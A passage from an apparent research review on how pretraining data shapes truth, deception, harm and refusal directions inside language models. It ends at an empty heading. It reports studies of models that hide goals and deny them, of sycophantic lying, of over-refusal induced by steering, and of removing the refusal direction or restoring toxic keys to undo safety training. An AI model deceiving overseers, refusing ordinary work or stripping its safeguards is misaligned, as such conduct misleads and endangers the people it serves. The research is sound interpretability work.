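Merullo and colleagues also tested whether a language model can be used to estimate how often a name appeared in its training corpus. They trained a regression model on LRE scores and the probability that the language model gave to the correct answer, then tested it on relations left out of its training. An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. For objects, about 70 per cent of estimates were correct, roughly 30 points more than when the regression used only the language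 model's probabilities and accuracy.

They then fitted the regression on one language model and applied it to the other, as an outsider might do with a model whose training data is secret. The figures are percentages of correct estimates:

| Fitted on, tested on | Quantity | With LRE scores | Without LRE scores | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, GPT-J | object count | 65 | 42 | 31 |
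| GPT-J, OLMo | object count | 49 | 41 | 41 |
| OLMo, GPT-J | pair count | 76 | 66 | 57 |
| GPT-J, OLMo | pair count | 68 | 60 | 67 |

The higher figures for pairs are misleading, because most pair counts are close together, so guessing the average already does well. Individual estimates can be far off. The true number of mentions of Princess Diana was 27,094, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry. The method can give a rough idea of which subjects a secret corpus covered, but it could not confirm that a developer had removed a particular fact.

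### Frequency or variety?

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would have meant pretraining new models on altered data. Frequent pairs differ from rare ones in other ways too. Web pages mention France and Paris in thousands of different sentences, whereas a faint star may appear in a few near-identical catalogue entries. The researchers speculate that how a text presents a fact has little effect on its encoding.

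An earlier experiment suggests it can have a large effect. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, one of which named the person's employer. They changed how the biographies presented the facts but kept the training settings the same. They then trained a nearly linear probe to predict the employer from the model's activations just after the person's name, before the text had stated any of the six facts.

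| Biographies of each person | Probe accuracy for employer (%) |
|---|---|
| One | about 2 |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 5.5 |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 97.0 |
| Five wordings, sentences in different orders | 99.9 |

Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5 per cent. In every version, the name and the employer appeared in the same biography, and the model read the biographies hundreds of times. This repetition alone was not enough for the model to link the employer to the name. When the sentences always came in the same order, the model could recite the text but had tied the employer to the preceding sentences instead.

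Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a fact's encoding can improve even when the text stating it stays the same. They added varied biographies of another 100,000 people to the pretraining data and fine-tuned the model on questions about those people. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, and probes showed that the model tied their details more directly to their names. A relation's average count could matter for a similar reason, since common pairs may teach the model a format it also uses for rare ones.

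These biographies are much more uniform than web text, so they probably exaggerate the effect. In an ordinary corpus, frequency and variety rise together, so a correlation of 0.82 cannot separate the two. This matters when adding pretraining data, because a thousand copies of one document may have far less effect than a thousand different documents.

### From capitals to harm

An LRE needs a list of subjects, each with its own object, and harm and deception have no such list. Merullo and colleagues left social associations out of their study for this reason. A model may associate pilots with men, but "pilot" does not lead to "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell to 0.42. They suspect that the counts are inaccurate, since a text can explain what a historian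 does without using the phrase in the dataset. Counts for harm or deception would probably be even less accurate, because a passage can describe either without using any particular word.

The results apply more directly to specific dangerous facts, such as which precursor a toxin requires, because these do have a subject and an object. If a pair appears a million times and a filter removes 99 per cent of the mentions, 10,000 remain, which is still above all three thresholds. Filtering would therefore have to be almost complete to change how a common fact is encoded, though a rare fact might lose its linear encoding after a modest cut. This is an extrapolation from correlations, and nobody has tested it on hazardous facts.

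### Experiments that change the frequency

A direct test would train two models on data that differs only in how often the pairs of one relation co-occur, then fit LREs to both. No published experiment seems to have done this. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) came close in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, where they trained 163-million-parameter models to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. With natural text, in which a few countries account for most mentions, the models at first tended to pick whichever country had appeared more often. When the researchers evened out the mentions in both the natural text and the practice questions, this bias nearly disappeared and the models learned the correct comparison sooner.

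The experiment shows that frequency affects what a model learns, but Chan and colleagues inferred the models' strategies from the models' answers and left open whether the activations track frequency. Evening out the number of mentions also meant choosing different pages, so the topics changed along with the counts.

Other experiments both alter the data and examine activations, but they don't vary how often a fact appears. Fu and colleagues removed associations between tokens in their experiments on numbers. To study toxicity, a safety-relevant concept, researchers have varied the share of toxic forum posts in the pretraining data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) varies how often the statements in a synthetic corpus are correct and fits linear classifiers to the activations throughout training.

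## True and false statements: how a truth direction forms, and what it says about deception

Counts of word pairs can explain why a model links France to Paris, but not why it would encode "The capital of France is Rome" and "Two plus two is five" similarly, as a truth direction requires. The direction does come from training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fitted probes to the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and of a copy with random weights. The probes' AUROC was 1.0 with the pretrained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random ones.

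Yet nobody labels pretraining text as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that a model learns to distinguish true statements from false ones because doing so helps it predict the next token.

### Why tracking truth improves prediction

Their premise is that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. As evidence, they use 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1 per cent of the events had not happened, and two events from the same article were both in that group about twice as often as chance predicts. This is weak support for the premise, because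 an accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as "false" under this scheme.

The benefit for prediction is easy to calculate. Suppose a document states the capital of France and then Churchill's nationality. Half of all documents are reliable and give both correct answers. The other half pick each answer at random from the same list of 100. A model that knows the facts can use the first statement to judge the document:

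| First statement | Chance that the document is reliable | Chance that the second answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| Correct | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.01 |

Training reduces the prediction loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Checking the first statement lowers the loss on the second answer from 4.28 bits to 3.36. Ravfogel and colleagues derive the saving for a model that knows which documents are reliable, when the list of possible answers is very long and a share ρ of documents is reliable:

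saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

It is 1 bit when half the documents are reliable, 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are, and nothing when all are.

### How a single layer can do it

The researchers built a transformer with one attention layer and trained it on sequences of four tokens: subject, answer, subject, answer. In the simplest version, attention averages all the tokens so far equally, and training adjusts only the matrix that sets what each token contributes to the average. After training, a subject and its correct answer make opposite contributions. "France" adds a Paris component and subtracts a France component, while "Paris" does the reverse, so the two cancel. "Rome" adds Italy and subtracts Rome, so nothing cancels after "France, Rome", and the averaged vector is longer than after "France, Paris".

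The layer then divides the vector by its length, a step called normalisation. If all the learned weights equal 1, the squared length at the first answer is 2 after a true statement and 3 after a false one. The vector also contains a fixed component of size 1 that marks the token's position. Normalisation shrinks this component to 1/√2, or 0.71, after a true statement and 1/√3, or 0.58, after a false one. A threshold between those values separates true from false statements about any subject, so the component's direction is a truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear classifier could separate true from false statements at this position without normalisation. Normalisation also makes the model more confident about the second answer when the first was correct.

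The model can only detect a mismatch once it has learned the right answer, so learning happens in two phases. The researchers trained a version with every parameter trainable, using 512 subjects and making 99 per cent of sequences reliable. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and by then it predicted correct answers even in unreliable sequences. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, and quite abruptly. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting correct answers after a false statement.

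Raising the share of reliable sequences delayed the separation, which still appeared at 99.9 per cent but never at 100 per cent. With attention fixed at equal weights, a direction formed even from true text alone, but when attention can change, purely true data encourages the model to ignore the first statement. These results suggest that removing every falsehood from a corpus could also remove the reason to encode falsity, though no filter for web text is likely to be that thorough.

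### Checks in larger models

Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, whose pretraining they did not control. Preceding a factual statement with two false sentences instead of two true ones made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable. A linear classifier applied to the model's activations separated true from false statements with over 95 per cent accuracy in all the middle and late layers. Shifting the activations in the direction from the average for false statements to the average for true ones tended to restore the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences.

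They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. Here the probe had to predict whether the sentences before a statement were all true or all false:

| Training step | Facts recalled (%) | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77.2 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap, perhaps because a real corpus keeps introducing new facts. The researchers found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. Large models may therefore respond to the same incentive through a different mechanism, though the experiments do not rule out a different incentive.

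"True" also has a narrow meaning in the one-layer model, namely the answer that most often follows a subject. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when correct and incorrect answers are equally common, using maths problems that each appeared once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 59.0 per cent of the probability, compared with the 50 per cent expected from matching the frequencies. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8 per cent. These results measure output rather than internal representations, but they suggest that widespread and consistent misinformation could fall on the "true" side of a truth direction.

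### The earlier idea: truthfulness as a trait of speakers

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offered a related explanation two years earlier. Web text comes from many sources, and those that tend to be truthful share features such as a formal style. A model can use these features to group sources into what the researchers call a persona, treat truthfulness as a trait of that persona, and carry it over to new topics.

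Joshi and colleagues drew part of their evidence from Alpaca, an early chat model. A probe applied to Alpaca's activations on a question, before it answered, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on truthful answers to common misconceptions raised the share of truthful answers on unrelated questions from 39 to 74 per cent. As they note, "no" is often the right answer in that dataset, so the model may partly have learned to say no. On a different set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error.

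Their other experiment altered the training data. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a correct and an incorrect meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 and incorrectly give 1. Four named speakers wrote the equations. In one corpus, two speakers were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In the other, each speaker was right about a different set of operators, so there was no generally truthful group. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on each corpus, then fitted probes to predict whether the model's next answer would be correct. The probes did better on operators they had not seen when the corpus contained a truthful group. Correct equations were also rarer in the corpus without a group, because at most one speaker was right about any operator, and this may explain part of the difference.

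Further probes could decode both the correct and the incorrect answer from the activations, regardless of which speaker came first in the equation. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected one. If large models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness might change which answer they select without changing the underlying encoding.

Later work has kept the idea of grouped sources but shown that stylistic cues are unnecessary. In the sequences that Ravfogel and colleagues used, only the facts distinguish reliable text from unreliable text. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses the speaker hypothesis to motivate probes that target personas. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues try to write a desired persona into the pretraining text.

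Truthfulness also involves more than one direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found some directions that identify nearly all kinds of true statement and others that identify only one kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along most of the specialised directions slightly favoured correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly favoured wrong ones.

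### Falsity, belief and intent

Deception involves more than a false statement. Suppose a car seller says, "The brakes are fine."

| Situation | Statement is false | Speaker thinks it is false | Speaker aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller has missed a fault | yes | no | no |
| An actor says the line beside a car with no brakes | yes | yes | no |
| The seller knows about the fault | yes | yes | yes |
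| The seller wrongly suspects a fault and hides it | no | yes | yes |
| The brakes work, and the seller mentions them to draw attention from the engine | no | no | yes |

The experiments on how truth directions form study only falsity. In the one-layer model experiment, the unreliable sequences contain random errors, and there is no speaker who knows the truth. The speakers in the arithmetic corpus have consistent habits that resemble beliefs, but they have no aims.

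Ying and colleagues tested how well a truth direction detects lying. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and maths questions, then repeated each one with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as sycophantic lying. In a second test, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, gave it true and false statements, and counted the true ones as lies because they broke the instruction. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements transferred well between subjects such as logic and geography, but scored only about 0.55 on these two tests. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect these lies.

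Neither test isolates an intention to mislead. A model that switches to an expert's answer may have been persuaded, and a true statement made during a game of pretence is not a clear example of a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the core problem as establishing what a model believes, since researchers cannot label a statement as a lie without knowing that.

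Other probes come closer to measuring belief and intent. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested eight models that had each learned a hidden goal and denied having it. On five of them, its probes detected the denials with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), detectors looked for signs of deception before an AI agent decided whether to deceive. Their average AUROC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.80 after ten. But even an accurate forecast doesn't show where the aim to deceive came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that in some well-known experiments, the prompt gives the model a goal that only deception can achieve.

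How researchers build such a probe also strongly affects what it detects. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7 per cent.

### What post-training changes

The direction for plain factual truth seems to change little during post-training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the post-trained version. On six datasets, the accuracy of these probes was within four percentage points of that of probes trained on the post-trained model. Steering the post-trained model with the base model's direction also worked about as well as steering it with its own.

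The truth direction's relation to lying is less stable. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 after post-training. Both results come from models with ordinary pretraining data, so they show that a direction formed in pretraining can persist, but not whether a direction altered through the data would persist equally well.

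### What mixing reliable and unreliable text should do

No published study appears to vary pretraining data and then measure how the model represents deception. The arithmetic experiment comes closest in how it varies the data, but it measures truthfulness. Minder and colleagues vary the pretraining text of models with up to three billion parameters, but measure deception only through choices in moral dilemmas. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares activations for honest and dishonest answers, but after changing the fine-tuning data rather than the pretraining data. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) notes that a widely used pretraining corpus includes emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and suggests studying the link between such text and deception.

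The theory does make a prediction about truth. If a truth direction forms because falsehoods cluster in documents, then mixing reliable and unreliable text within documents should weaken it. The France and Churchill example can put numbers on this. Keep the overall share of reliable statements at one half, but let the second statement's reliability be independent of the first's in some documents:

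| Documents with independent statements | Second answer correct, after a correct first | Second answer correct, after a wrong first | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| All | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0 |

The saving falls by four fifths when only half the documents are mixed. This is an inference, because Ravfogel and colleagues always gave both statements in a sequence the same reliability. Partial mixing might only delay the truth direction, since in their experiments it formed even when the data was 99 per cent reliable. The saving there is at most about 0.08 bits, less than half the saving in the table's middle row.

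Labels within a document could also offset the mixing of true and false claims. A fact-checking page, for example, puts a false claim next to its correction but labels the claim as false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that fine-tuning on false documents changed what a model treated as true, but much less when the training text included an instruction to pretend. The prediction therefore applies mainly to documents that don't mark their unreliable parts.

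A direct test would pretrain two models on the same text, but with passages swapped between reliable and unreliable documents in one of the corpora. Researchers would then need to run truth probes and deception probes on identical test passages in both models. The two kinds of probe could well give different results, because ordinary truth probes miss most sycophantic lying.

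## Harmfulness in OLMo 3: what forms in pretraining and what fine-tuning changes

The Allen Institute published checkpoints, or saved copies, of Olmo 3 7B from every stage of training, so researchers can follow how one model comes to encode a concept. In a 2026 technical report, Maruyama and Pace used 39 of these checkpoints to do this for harmfulness. Twenty-eight come from pretraining, starting with the untrained network, and seven come from the two shorter stages that follow. The last four are the base model and the model after each stage of post-training.

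The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a public dataset that sorts them into categories. Maruyama and Pace used the seven most common: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. For each category and checkpoint, they computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 15 from 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They also computed a general harm direction from a balanced mixture of the seven categories. They chose layer 15 because the general direction had its highest AUROC there in the finished assistant.

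### High scores from an untrained network

Maruyama and Pace tested each direction on about 150 new harmful prompts from the same category and an equal number from Alpaca. AUROC was already around 0.9 at step 0, when every parameter was still random. An untrained network has learned nothing about harm, so the high score must have come from some other difference between the two sets of prompts.

The probe was probably using individual words. An untrained network gives each token a random vector, but a token gets the same vector every time it appears. Suppose "steal" gets (2, −1), "bake" gets (−1, 1) and "pilfer" gets (−1, 2), and that other words don't affect the score. If the harmful training prompts contain "steal" and the harmless ones contain "bake", the harm direction is (3, −2). A new prompt with "steal" then scores 8 and one with "bake" scores −5, so the probe separates them perfectly.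 But a prompt with "pilfer" scores −7, so the probe ranks it as less harmful than the prompt with "bake".

To test this explanation, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. Early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum even at step 0, so the rewriting had not removed every cue. The rewriting may also have added a cue, because only the instructions for harmful prompts asked for the same length and punctuation as the training prompts.

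### Test sets matched for wording and format

Better test sets came from an earlier study, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but only 0 to 43 per cent accurate on malicious prompts from other datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84 to 100 per cent on the familiar datasets, so the probes could have reached their high accuracy there without using the prompts' meaning.

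Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each malicious prompt and keep the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In a further step, GPT-4o paraphrased these cleaned prompts so that they no longer had the form of the malicious originals. The figures are the percentages that the probes classified correctly, for prompts from a collection called AdvBench:

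| Model | Original test set | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes wrongly labelled about three quarters of the cleaned prompts malicious, and most of those errors disappeared when the phrasing changed. Alarming words also misled the probes, which wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

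When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time. They conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes do not detect that knowledge. This is plausible, but they report the result only for the original prompts, and asking about bread and bombs would have been a harder test.

The low accuracy on cleaned prompts could also come from a badly placed threshold, even if the probes ranked bomb prompts above bread prompts. Maruyama and Pace avoided this problem by computing AUROC on the same test sets:

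| Test set | AUROC over training |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | high from step 0 |
| Reworded prompts | lower early on in some categories, with sudden jumps |
| Malicious prompts from another dataset, against ordinary ones | unexpectedly high at some early checkpoints |
| Malicious prompts, against cleaned versions | near 0.5 at step 0, then a fairly steady rise |
| Malicious prompts, against cleaned and paraphrased versions | high again at some early checkpoints |

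Only the comparison between malicious prompts and their cleaned versions gave the curve expected if a model learns a concept gradually. Paraphrasing the harmless half brought back a difference in sentence form, and the early scores rose again. Maruyama and Pace therefore treat AUROC on ordinary test data as a first signal that is inflated and probably superficial.

They also shuffled the harmful and harmless labels in the training data 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but individual runs varied widely at late checkpoints. By then the activations contain strong patterns, and a slight imbalance in the shuffled labels can line up with one of them. A single run with random labels could therefore make a meaningless probe look good. A truthfulness direction computed for comparison did not start near the maximum, so the problem at step 0 may come more from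 the harm datasets than from the method.

### What settles early and what takes longer

Maruyama and Pace also used cosine similarity to measure the entanglement, or overlap, between the directions for different concepts. Each category's similarity to general harm changed sharply in roughly the first 1,000 steps, then stayed broadly stable for the rest of pretraining. Violence and non-violent crime were close to the general direction, discrimination was further away, and privacy was the clearest outlier. The similarities between pairs of categories took longer to settle, with most of the change occurring before step 100,000, and the seven categories never merged into one direction.

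Some of this overlap may come from a difference in style between the datasets. Each of the seven directions is the average for a BeaverTails category minus an average of Alpaca prompts, so any such difference appears in all seven. For example, if the harmless average is (0, 0), the violence average (4, 1) and the privacy average (4, −1), the violence and privacy directions have a cosine similarity of 0.88. But if the first number reflects only dataset style and the second reflects content, the two directions are opposite in content. Much of the pattern between categories was already visible at step 0, which suggests that shared words or formats contribute to it.

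The variance of activations within both the harmful and harmless groups of prompts also fell by several orders of magnitude as training went on. This alone can improve a probe's score, because tighter groups are easier to separate even if the direction between them stays the same.

Maruyama and Pace also tested whether a direction from one checkpoint works at another. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated the prompts throughout pretraining but did worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked at later checkpoints in both phases, and directions from the finished assistant worked on checkpoints from about the same step onward. Maruyama and Pace infer that post-training did not create the final harm direction from scratch. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they ran these tests on the original prompts, where word cues inflate scores.

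Steering provides separate evidence. The researchers added directions from six checkpoints to the finished assistant's activations. The earliest directions made the output incoherent, and adjusting their length did not give reliable control. From about step 100,000, a ninth of the way to the last pretraining checkpoint in the sample, small amounts of steering changed the refusal rate predictably without garbling much of the text. With only six checkpoints, step 100,000 is an approximate starting point. Because the researchers always steered the finished model, an early direction could fail because the model's activations later changed, even if the early model used that direction.

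### Harmfulness is not refusal

Steering also affected refusals unevenly. Without steering, the assistant refused about 31 per cent of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. Adding a harm direction raised refusals to nearly 100 per cent in some cases, but subtracting it lowered them only modestly. If harmfulness and refusal were the same thing inside the model, one would expect subtraction to lower refusals more.

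*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) identified a direction for refusal. Adding it made a model refuse harmless instructions. For example, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Many researchers then assumed that this direction also represented harm.

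In steering experiments, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* showed that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. It also found that the two signals are clearest at different tokens. In a chat prompt, formatting markers follow the user's last word. At the last token of the request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the last marker, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so a harmful request that the model accepted was close to accepted harmless ones.

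The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. A detector they built from the signal in Alibaba's Qwen2 model reached 75 per cent accuracy on harmful requests disguised by persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe text. Because persuasive requests tend to avoid blunt phrasing, this result is better evidence that the model really encodes harm than accuracy on standard prompts would be. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

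### What preference training changes inside a model

The idea that safety training leaves the underlying model intact comes largely from a study of toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a small early model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred text relative to rejected text. Toxicity, as scored by an automated tool, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

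The explanation lies in the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers in GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 pairs of vectors, called keys and values:

feed-forward update = sum over all pairs of f(activation · key) × value

The dot is an inner product, and f keeps positive numbers roughly as they are and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. So a key determines when its value is added to the activation, and how strongly. Lee and colleagues found values that made insults and obscenities more likely. DPO barely changed those values or any other set of weights in the model, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between the weights before and after. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the activations so that the keys for the toxic values responded less.

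For example, suppose a toxic key is (1, 0) and the activation is (2, 1). Their inner product is 2. If training shifts the activation to (0.2, 1), the inner product falls to 0.2 and the toxic value contributes little. Multiplying the key by 10 brings the inner product back to 2. Lee and colleagues did this to just seven keys in the trained model, and its toxicity returned to 0.458, so the model had kept the toxic values and learned to bypass them.

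They suspected that the changes were small because preference training often penalises the model for departing from its original version. If so, methods without that penalty might change the model more. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods on three models. PPO and GRPO reward replies that the model generates. DPO, SimPO and ORPO use pairs of better and worse replies, and KTO uses single replies labelled good or bad. After training, linear probes had to tell preferred replies from rejected ones:

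| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| PPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| SimPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| DPO | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| ORPO | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.912 |
| GRPO | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| KTO | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.988 |

The scores are AUROC at each model's best layer. The penalty does not explain the pattern. DPO uses the original model as a reference and lowered the scores in two of the three models, while SimPO uses no reference model and left them almost unchanged.

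Sinha and colleagues attribute the lower scores to DPO rotating features the model already had and to ORPO weakening them. They found these features with a dictionary fitted jointly to the activations before and after training, but about 95 per cent of its entries were inactive by the end, so the explanation is based on a small part of the dictionary. ORPO also made Llama worse in general, cutting its score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12.

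The probe scores may also not be directly comparable, because the researchers drew each method's test replies from the version of the dataset used to train it, and KTO had its own version. KTO's high scores could partly reflect easier data. Data cannot explain every difference, because PPO and GRPO shared a version and still diverged. In this study, "no further training" means a public assistant that had already gone through post-training, and the probes measured preference, not harm. The study therefore shows that preference methods can differ greatly in their internal effects, but not what any of them does to a harm direction formed in pretraining.

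### Returning to pretrained behaviour

If safety training leaves most of a model unchanged, later training might bring the old behaviour back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues call this tendency to revert elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressor, because text that it predicts well takes fewer bits to store. They argue that when further training disturbs the model, its compression of each earlier dataset changes inversely with that dataset's size, so the model forgets smaller datasets faster.

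Olmo 3 7B saw about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as the Olmo 3 family's post-training data contains. If the rate at which fit deteriorates were exactly inversely proportional to the amount of data, the model's fit to the post-training data would deteriorate about 130 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. In experiments, Ji and colleagues found that elasticity grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. Elasticity could help explain why even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour. But the theory assumes a particular statistical structure in the data, and the researchers did not test it across a full cycle of pretraining and alignment. It also concerns how well a model predicts text and does not address what happens to its activations.

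Training an assistant on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the pretrained model in assistants fine-tuned this way. If such an assistant were simply reverting to its pretrained state, it should do badly on the same questions as the pretrained model.

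The two models' harmlessness scores matched only weakly. On 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful topics, their correlation averaged about 0.3, which accounts for 9 per cent of the variation. The overall distributions of scores usually differed too. Before the narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues also recorded a model's activations as it read each question, and used them to predict how well the fine-tuned assistant would later answer. These predictions were more accurate, explaining 20 to 50 per cent of the variation, whether the activations came from the pretrained model or from the original assistant.

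The outcome therefore depends partly on something present before the narrow fine-tuning. This may just be the subject of the question, since activations encode subject matter and any misaligned model gives worse answers on some subjects. The fine-tuning data also mattered, because the same assistant went wrong on different questions after training on different datasets, which would not happen if it had reverted completely.

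### A thin layer or a reorganisation?

These studies can be read as showing either that fine-tuning adds a thin layer of behaviour over concepts from pretraining or that it reorganises those concepts. The results for Olmo 3 7B seem at first to support reorganisation. When Maruyama and Pace compared each direction with its earlier versions, they found the largest single shift between the base model and the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. The shift appeared in every category and persisted through the rest of post-training. They do not know how many training steps separate the two checkpoints, so they cannot tell whether the change was unusually fast.

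Directions can shift a lot without changing how concepts relate to one another. Suppose the direction for violence is (1, 0) and the one for privacy is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If both rotate by 40 degrees, each has a similarity of only 0.77 to its original direction, but their similarity to each other is still 0.6. If only the privacy direction rotated by 40 degrees, their similarity to each other would change.

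*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found something close to such a rotation in the same model. It measured a broader concept than harm, using three directions that separate moral from neutral text. The directions' similarity to their final pretrained version was 0.869 by step 1,000 and 0.999 at the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 0.757, an angle of about 40 degrees, and preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed it further. A probe for moral content scored 100 per cent at every checkpoint, so it is little help in identifying what changed.

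The harm categories mostly kept their relations to one another through the same transition, which also suggests a rotation. But supervised fine-tuning did move privacy and hate speech closer to general harm. Directions taken after post-training raised refusals at lower steering strengths than directions from pretraining did.

Post-training appears to have built most of the assistant's refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson compared this direction with the one that separates harmful from harmless requests at the same position in the base model. The similarity was only 0.155, though that is about twice the level that matched random comparisons rarely exceed. It hardly changed over the last 13 checkpoints before post-training. The similarity may be low partly because that position is a chat marker, whose role the model learns mainly in post-training. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals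 from 25 per cent to zero, while accuracy on moral judgement fell only from 75 to 73 per cent.

To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. Copying only the components that encode moral content reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on moral judgement but 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. The test used only 42 pairs, and a related estimate of the gap had a confidence interval that included zero. Refusal is much harder to describe as separate from moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B, where the corresponding figures were 79 and 85 per cent and removing refusal lowered the accuracy of moral judgement from 75 to 60 per cent.

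The evidence suggests that post-training adds only a thin layer to Olmo 3 7B in one important respect. The model's refusals depend on a direction in its activations that post-training mostly created, and which draws on only part of what pretraining taught the model about harm and morality. Fine-tuning also shifts the model's representations of the pretrained concepts, but they largely move together. A developer who improved the encoding of harm through the pretraining data might therefore see little change in refusals unless post-training also connected refusal to the improved encoding. This is an inference, because every Olmo 3 checkpoint in these studies comes from a single pretraining corpus, so the studies did not test how a different corpus would have changed the directions.

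## Adding toxic forum posts to the pretraining data

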